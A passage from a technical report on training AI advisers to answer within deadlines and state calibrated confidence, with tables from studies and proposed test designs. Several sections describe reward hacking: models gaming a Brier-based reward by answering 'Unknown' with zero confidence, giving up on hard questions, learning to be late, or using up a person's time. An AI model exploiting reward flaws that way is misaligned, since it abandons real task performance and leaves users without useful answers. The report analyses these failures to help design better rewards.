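Real-time practice made the largest difference. New observations helped mostly at 200 tokens, perhaps because the model then had time to use them. Rising pressure helped most on familiar tasks with short intervals. The researchers added the parts in a fixed order, so the table can't show the effect of each one alone.

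They also compared the method with a strict limit on the reasoning before each move. On a new Frogger task with 50 tokens between updates, the model with the strict limit never ran out of time but made so many bad moves that it won only 24% of games. The model with all three parts won 69%. With 400 tokens, the strict limit did slightly better, winning 97% against 95%. A strict limit may therefore be enough for an organisation whose decision windows are fairly long.

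These results come from one model with 4 billion parameters in two games that each have a handful of possible moves, with time measured in tokens. The rising schedule requires control over how fast the world changes, which a trainer has in a simulator but not in an emergency department. A developer could replay recorded incidents at different speeds. That would work for judging whether an alarm is real, but a recording can't show what an intruder would have done if the team had isolated a different machine.

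### Rewards for meeting a deadline

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, trained Qwen3-8B to work within time limits measured in seconds. They gave it a limit with each problem and a timer it could consult while it reasoned. The model first learned from worked solutions in which a larger model used the timer. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, giving any late answer a reward of zero. An on-time answer received a small reward if it was wrong but in the right format, and a larger one if it was right. They also scaled the reported generation times during training to imitate faster and slower computers.

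They then set limits at 75% of the time the model had needed without one. The table shows how often it finished.

| Training | Competition mathematics | Graduate science | Easier mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30.0% | 36.0% | 48.0% |
| Worked solutions | 46.7% | 48.0% | 56.0% |
| Worked solutions, then ordinary reinforcement learning | 33.3% | 46.0% | 48.0% |
| Worked solutions, then timed reinforcement learning | 53.3% | 52.0% | 56.0% |

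Most of the improvement came from the worked solutions, and ordinary reinforcement learning undid much of it. Even the best version missed almost half its deadlines, so an organisation would still need software that cuts the model off and forces an answer. Finishing on time also helped less on hard problems. In competition mathematics, the share of answers finished on time rose by 23 percentage points, but accuracy rose by only 7 points.

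This reward gave right answers a bonus that grew with the share of the time limit the model had used. The bonus followed the curve sin(π*t*/2*T*) for an answer after *t* seconds with a limit of *T*, so a right answer at half the limit got 71% of the maximum bonus and one at the last moment got all of it. If a person has to check the answer, this trains the adviser to use up the person's time. A developer could drop the bonus, or set *T* to the adviser's own share of the time available.

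Ma and colleagues also found that the best model size depends on how quickly the model's tools respond. In one text game where actions had no delay, a model with 8 billion parameters beat one with 32 billion because it could try more actions in the same time. When each action took about 50 seconds, the larger model did best in all four games. A security adviser that waits a long time for each log search may likewise do better with a slower model that chooses its searches well.

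*Interoception*, a 2026 Stanford student report by Singh, gives a less encouraging result. Qwen3-4B had to combine given numbers to reach a target within a simulated time limit of 1 to 40 seconds. After every 128 tokens, a message told it how much time was left. Without extra training, the model took longer when it had more time (a correlation of 0.79), but it solved only 15% of the problems. Training it for correctness raised that to 55%, but the correlation fell to zero and the model never gave a final answer on 42% of the problems.

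Singh tried several rewards that combined accuracy and timing, but none preserved both. A large timing bonus gave a correlation of 0.90 but an accuracy of 17%. Halving the bonus raised accuracy to 50% but eliminated the correlation.

A difference in rewards may explain why Ma and colleagues did better than Singh. Singh still rewarded late answers, and in the original version a right answer at twice the budget earned half the reward. Singh also ran most settings only once, and the correlation between answer time and budget is a poor measure for an adviser. A model that always answered after five seconds would show no correlation, but it would never miss a ten-second deadline. Both studies suggest that training for accuracy alone can weaken whatever ability a model has to judge time.

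The untrained model's behaviour may be the more useful finding, because an organisation could try the same prompts without training anything, if the adviser's software lets it add messages while the model reasons. Singh's model received repeated reminders and an instruction to answer when time was nearly up. In the tests of interrupted reasoning, stating a token limit once at the start hardly changed how long a model reasoned.

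### Rewards at several stopping points

Often nobody knows the deadline in advance. In *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models to have a good answer ready whenever someone stops them. They let the model reason for up to 8,000 tokens, then made it answer from the first 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens of that reasoning. The reward was the average score of the four answers. A model that works out the right answer after 5,000 tokens is wrong at the first two stops and right at the last two, so it earns 0.5. A model that works it out after 1,500 tokens earns 1, whereas ordinary training would reward both equally.

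The researchers tested a model with 1.5 billion parameters on five sets of mathematics problems. The last column shows its average accuracy over 32 token limits, from very short to the full 8,000.

| Training | Accuracy at the full limit | Average accuracy over all limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 45.6% | 39.8% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 50.7% | 43.0% |
| New method, reasoning scored at the full limit only | 52.7% | 44.9% |
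| New method, reasoning scored at all four stops | 52.5% | 46.0% |

Scoring the reasoning at all four stops raised the average by 1.1 points, with almost no loss at the full limit. The other 1.9 points of the gain over ordinary training came from the rest of the method, which included practice at writing an answer from unfinished reasoning. A developer could add that practice on its own.

A hurried adviser would need much earlier stops. At 50 tokens per second, even the first stop comes after 40 seconds, when a triage nurse may have moved on to the next patient.

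*Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking* (2026) adds a progress reward equal to the change in score since the previous stop. This reward identifies which stretch of reasoning helped and penalises a model for abandoning a right answer. But if all stops count equally, the changes add up to the score at the last stop, so the reward also puts extra weight on the final answer. A developer who cares most about early answers should keep the reward small.

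### Rewards for honest confidence

None of these rewards depends on the adviser's stated confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence with each answer and rewarded it with correctness minus the Brier score:

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²,

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence. Suppose an answer has a 0.6 chance of being right. If the model states 0.6, it earns 0.84 when right and −0.36 when wrong, an average of 0.36. If it states 0.95, it earns 0.9975 when right and −0.9025 when wrong, an average of only 0.2375.

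For a true chance *p*, the average reward is

*p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

As with the Brier score alone, the second term is zero when the stated confidence is honest. The reward is then *p*², which grows as the answer becomes more likely to be right. The model therefore gets the most reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating the true chance that it is right.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require facts from two paragraphs, and removed some of those paragraphs so that the model would often be unsure. They tested it on similar questions and on six other sets of questions.

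| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on other questions | Tokens per answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 | |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 | 92 |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 249 |
| Same, without written analysis of its uncertainty | 61.7% | 0.09 | 0.26 | 113 |

The new reward almost eliminated calibration error on the kind of question the model had trained on, with little loss of accuracy. Writing out an analysis of its uncertainty more than doubled the length of the model's answers, and most of the improvement remained when the analysis was left out. When time is short, an adviser should probably skip the analysis and give its confidence as a number.

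On unfamiliar questions, the calibration error was still 0.21. In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) used the same reward to train another 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, and its calibration error on graduate science questions was worse, at 0.56. A hospital therefore can't assume that an adviser that reports its confidence honestly on one kind of case will do so on another.

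The reward needs the correctness term because, with a plain negative Brier score, a model can get a perfect score of zero by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained a model with this reward. Its accuracy fell to almost nothing, and it sometimes answered "Unknown" with confidence 0.

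The same thing can happen to some of a model's answers if the Brier score has too much weight. With a weight of *k*, an honest answer with a probability *p* of being correct earns *p* − *kp*(1 − *p*) on average. If *k* is 2, this is negative whenever *p* is below one half, so the model does better by giving up on every question it will probably get wrong. On the hardest reading questions, accuracy was 21.0% after training for correctness alone, 20.3% with a weight of 1 and 9.6% with a weight of 2. Tan and colleagues show that a model never gains by giving up if the weight is 1 or less.

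Even then, training can go wrong in practice. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a model trained with Damani's reward. The model's Brier score on competition mathematics generally kept improving after its accuracy had started to fall. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proposes training the answer and the confidence separately, so that the reward for calibration can't change the answers.

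Log loss distinguishes very small probabilities, which could make it better for warnings of attack, but its penalties have no upper limit, so it can also make giving up worthwhile. Tan and colleagues found that a log score with a much smaller weight did no visible damage to accuracy, and they suggest keeping stated confidence between about 0.5% and 99.5%. An adviser with those limits could not distinguish 99.5% from 99.99%, which would remove part of log loss's advantage.

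### A proposal for combining the two

An adviser needs both a usable answer and an honest confidence whenever time runs out. The proposal here is to combine the two kinds of training, which none of these studies has done in full:

1. Choose stopping times at random, in seconds, with each deadline appearing about as often as it does in the real work.
2. At each stop, force an answer and a stated confidence.
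3. Score each pair with correctness minus the Brier score, and average the scores.

Suppose one model's chance of being right is 50%, 70% and 90% at three equally likely stops. If it reports its confidence honestly, it earns an average of (0.25 + 0.49 + 0.81) / 3 = 0.52. Another honest model, with chances of 70%, 80% and 85%, earns 0.62. The training would favour the second model, although its final answer is less likely to be right. The stopping times should be the moments when the answer must reach the person, leaving enough time to read it and act.

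A poor choice of score for late answers can ruin training for honest early ones. Suppose a designer gives a late answer zero and scores all others with a plain negative Brier score. An honest answer with a 60% chance of being right then scores −0.24 on average, and one with a 95% chance scores −0.05. No on-time answer can score above zero, so the adviser would learn to be late.

Adding the correctness term removes this incentive, because an honest answer then earns *p*² on average, which is never below zero. But it also rewards the adviser for answering when the nurse would do better alone. An adviser with a 50% chance of being right earns an average of 0.25 for answering, even if the nurse would have been right 80% of the time without it.

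A late answer should therefore get the same score as the fallback. If the fallback is right with probability *f*, and its stated confidence is also *f*, it scores *f*² on average. The adviser then gains by answering exactly when its own chance of being right, *p*, is greater than *f*. In the nurse's case, silence scores 0.64 on average, so an adviser with a 50% chance of being right should leave the decision to her, and one with a 90% chance should answer.

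The correctness term is still necessary with this rule. Suppose the fallback is to do nothing and is right only 20% of the time. A plain negative Brier score gives it −0.16, because it is predictably wrong, and gives an honest 60% answer −0.24. The adviser would therefore stay silent and leave people with the worse option. With the correctness term, the fallback scores 0.04 and the answer scores 0.36.

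If some mistakes do more harm than others, the designer could replace correctness with the value of the action taken. The weight on the Brier score should then not exceed the difference in value between a right answer and a wrong one. Otherwise the adviser could again gain from giving up on low-stakes cases.

The closest test of the proposal supports part of it. Wang and colleagues stopped a model at several points and compared applying a Brier penalty to its confidence at each stop with applying one only at the end. Penalizing confidence at every stop cut the calibration error from 0.224 to 0.064 on the 2024 problems from a mathematics competition, and accuracy hardly changed (49.6% and 49.3%). On the 2025 problems, the error fell from 0.317 to 0.171 and accuracy fell from 36.6% to 35.0%.

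But they rewarded only the final answer for being right, and they read the confidence from the model's internal activity instead of asking the model to state it. Another reward widened the gap in confidence between stops that probably led to a right answer and stops that probably didn't, and it produced better-calibrated confidence than the Brier penalty on both sets. Developers should therefore start with the Brier score and compare it with alternatives.

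An adviser could also use its early confidence to decide whether to keep reasoning. In *StartLux-Decision*, Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026) trained models that first assign a probability to each option without reasoning. If the highest probability is at least 90%, the model answers at once. Otherwise, it reasons, assigns new probabilities and combines them with the first set. The training rewards reasoning for how much it improves the probabilities, measured with a proper scoring rule, and penalises excessive length.

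On 7,800 test questions, such as whether a set of rules permits a data export, the largest model answered 39% immediately and got 96% of those right. On the others, reasoning raised its accuracy from 57% to 93%. A nurse using such an adviser would get answers to most easy questions with almost no wait. For the rest, the software could show the model's initial probabilities as a provisional answer, provided they are honest.

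### Testing at each deadline

A buyer can't judge any of this from one accuracy figure. A better test would be to run the adviser on the same cases at several deadlines and plot delivered value and calibration against the deadline. The results below are invented and assume that the fallback is right on 60% of the cases where the adviser is late.

| Deadline | Answers on time | On-time answers that are right | Average confidence | Decisions right, with fallback |
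| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 seconds | 40% | 70% | 88% | 64% |
| 15 seconds | 80% | 80% | 85% | 76% |
| 45 seconds | 98% | 86% | 87% | 85.5% |

At 45 seconds, this adviser is useful and its confidence is about right. At 5 seconds, it adds only 4 percentage points to what the fallback achieves alone, and it overstates its accuracy by 18 points. Hiremath and Hiremath define this overconfidence gap, average confidence minus accuracy, for each reasoning budget in tokens, but testers should measure it at each deadline in seconds. They should also report the Brier score, since an adviser can close the gap by stating its average accuracy every time.

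As the deadline tests showed, testers need to record the value and arrival time of every answer. They should also decide which cases are hard before seeing any answers. Barazandeh and colleagues did this with two simple rules for accepting samples. They called a decision easy if both rules chose the best action, conflicting if only one did, and hard if neither did. A hospital could do something similar with its existing triage protocols.

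Calibration results should cover the answers people will see. One of Zhuang and colleagues' models checked other models' answers. When its confidence was between 80% and 90%, it was right 92% of the time on individual answers. When software picked the highest-scoring of 32 candidates, the model was right only 78% of the time at the same stated confidence, because picking the highest score also favors answers the model overrated. An adviser that makes several attempts and shows the most confident one could have the same problem. Zhuang and colleagues recalibrated the confidence for each method of selection, which reduced the gaps to 2.7 percentage points or less.

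The organisation should repeat the test with as many simultaneous requests as it expects in its busiest hour, since a surge can make almost every answer late. Testers should also switch the adviser off without warning during some runs, to check that staff notice and can carry out the fallback in the time left.

### Testing with the people who will use it

The final test is whether people make better decisions with the adviser. Testers could randomly assign cases to four groups: no adviser, one early answer, one slower answer, and an early answer with later revisions. Trained staff would work at their usual pace with their usual interruptions, and testers would score the action each person took before the deadline.

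In the group with revisions, the testers should count every change and record what happened next, including any action that someone began on the first answer and then had to reverse. Suppose the adviser revises 12 answers in 100 cases, correcting nine and spoiling three. If people accept every change, six more decisions are right. If they accept only six of the corrections and two of the bad changes, the gain is four. Because people tend to stay close to the first answer they see, a reward that treats the early and final answers equally may give the early one too little weight.

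Such tests need many decisions. In an earlier worked example, showing a draft raised the share of right decisions from 89% to 91%. Testers would need about 3,500 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, and more if the same few people made most of the decisions. A trial with a hundred cases could reveal that staff ignore revisions, but it would be too small to show that drafts improve the results.

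### What testing can't establish about rare events

Suppose one in a million of the alarm conditions an adviser examines is a real attack, and the adviser detects 99.9% of attacks but raises a false alarm in 0.1% of harmless cases. Out of a billion cases, 1,000 are attacks, and the adviser detects 999 of them. It also raises about a million false alarms, so only about one in a thousand of its alarms is real.

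An honest adviser would therefore say that such an alarm has about a 0.1% chance of being real. If a second, independent sensor of the same quality also reported an attack, the probability would rise to about 50%, and a third would raise it to 99.9%. Running the model again on the same data, or letting it reason for longer, would not have this effect, because the second result would probably repeat the errors of the first.

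Ordinary scores are almost useless here because attacks are so rare. A program that always answers "no attack" is right 99.9999% of the time and has a nearly perfect Brier score. Testers have to report missed attacks and false alarms separately, and then calculate how likely an alarm is to be real at the rate of attacks they expect.

Even a perfect test result only puts an upper limit on an adviser's likely error rate. An adviser with a true error rate of 0.1% has about a 5% chance of making no errors in 3,000 independent trials, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. So 3,000 trials without an error support only the claim that the error rate is below about 0.1%. In general, the limit is about three divided by the number of trials. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take three million trials without an error, and a crew that judged one case a minute without a break would need almost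 six years.

The trials must also be independent. Sixteen versions of one patient's story don't count as sixteen patients. In the test of ChatGPT Health, one asthma case accounted for most of the missed emergencies. Nobody has a set of real nuclear attacks to test on, so any measured detection rate would apply to simulated attacks.

An adviser is much easier to test in triage than in missile warning. If nurses give 3.3% of patients too low an urgency level, 3,000 patients would include about 100 such errors, enough to compare an adviser with the nurses. A hospital could therefore justify trusting an adviser more as evidence accumulates. For missile warning, no feasible test of the adviser alone could justify acting on its alarm without independent sensors.

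### What the first message should contain

AI developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to express uncertainty when it should affect what the user does, and to be more careful when a mistake could do serious harm. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to be calibrated and to direct people to emergency services or basic safety information when a life is at risk. Both companies revise these documents, so an organisation should check the current versions. These passages cover what a model says but not whether someone with a minute to decide should get a reply after five seconds or a better one after thirty, so the organisation that installs the adviser has to decide that.

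It also has to decide what an early answer looks like. A useful first message would contain the answer, the confidence, what would change the answer, and when the next update will come. For the order-processing server in the earlier example, it might read:

> Isolate the order server now. 30% chance of an intruder; threshold 10%. A scheduled data migration would explain this. Next update: 20 seconds.

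At four words a second, this takes about six seconds to read. The recommendation comes first because the analyst may not have time to read the rest. The message has to make clear that 30% is the chance of an intruder. "Isolate the server, 30% confidence" would suggest that isolation is probably a mistake, although at these costs it is the better choice. For the same reason, the Brier score used in training should in this case compare the 30% with whether there was an intruder.

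The third sentence gives the analyst something specific to check. A colleague may know about the migration even if the adviser can't see the schedule. If nothing people can find out in time could change the answer, the adviser should say that instead, so that nobody wastes the remaining seconds looking.

An analyst who knows when the next update is due can decide whether to wait for it. The update should arrive at that time even if nothing has changed, so that the analyst can treat a missing one as a sign that the adviser has failed and use the fallback. If the answer has changed, the update should begin with the change and the reason for it, such as "Changed: reconnect the server. Migration confirmed." Someone who has already acted can then see at once what to undo.
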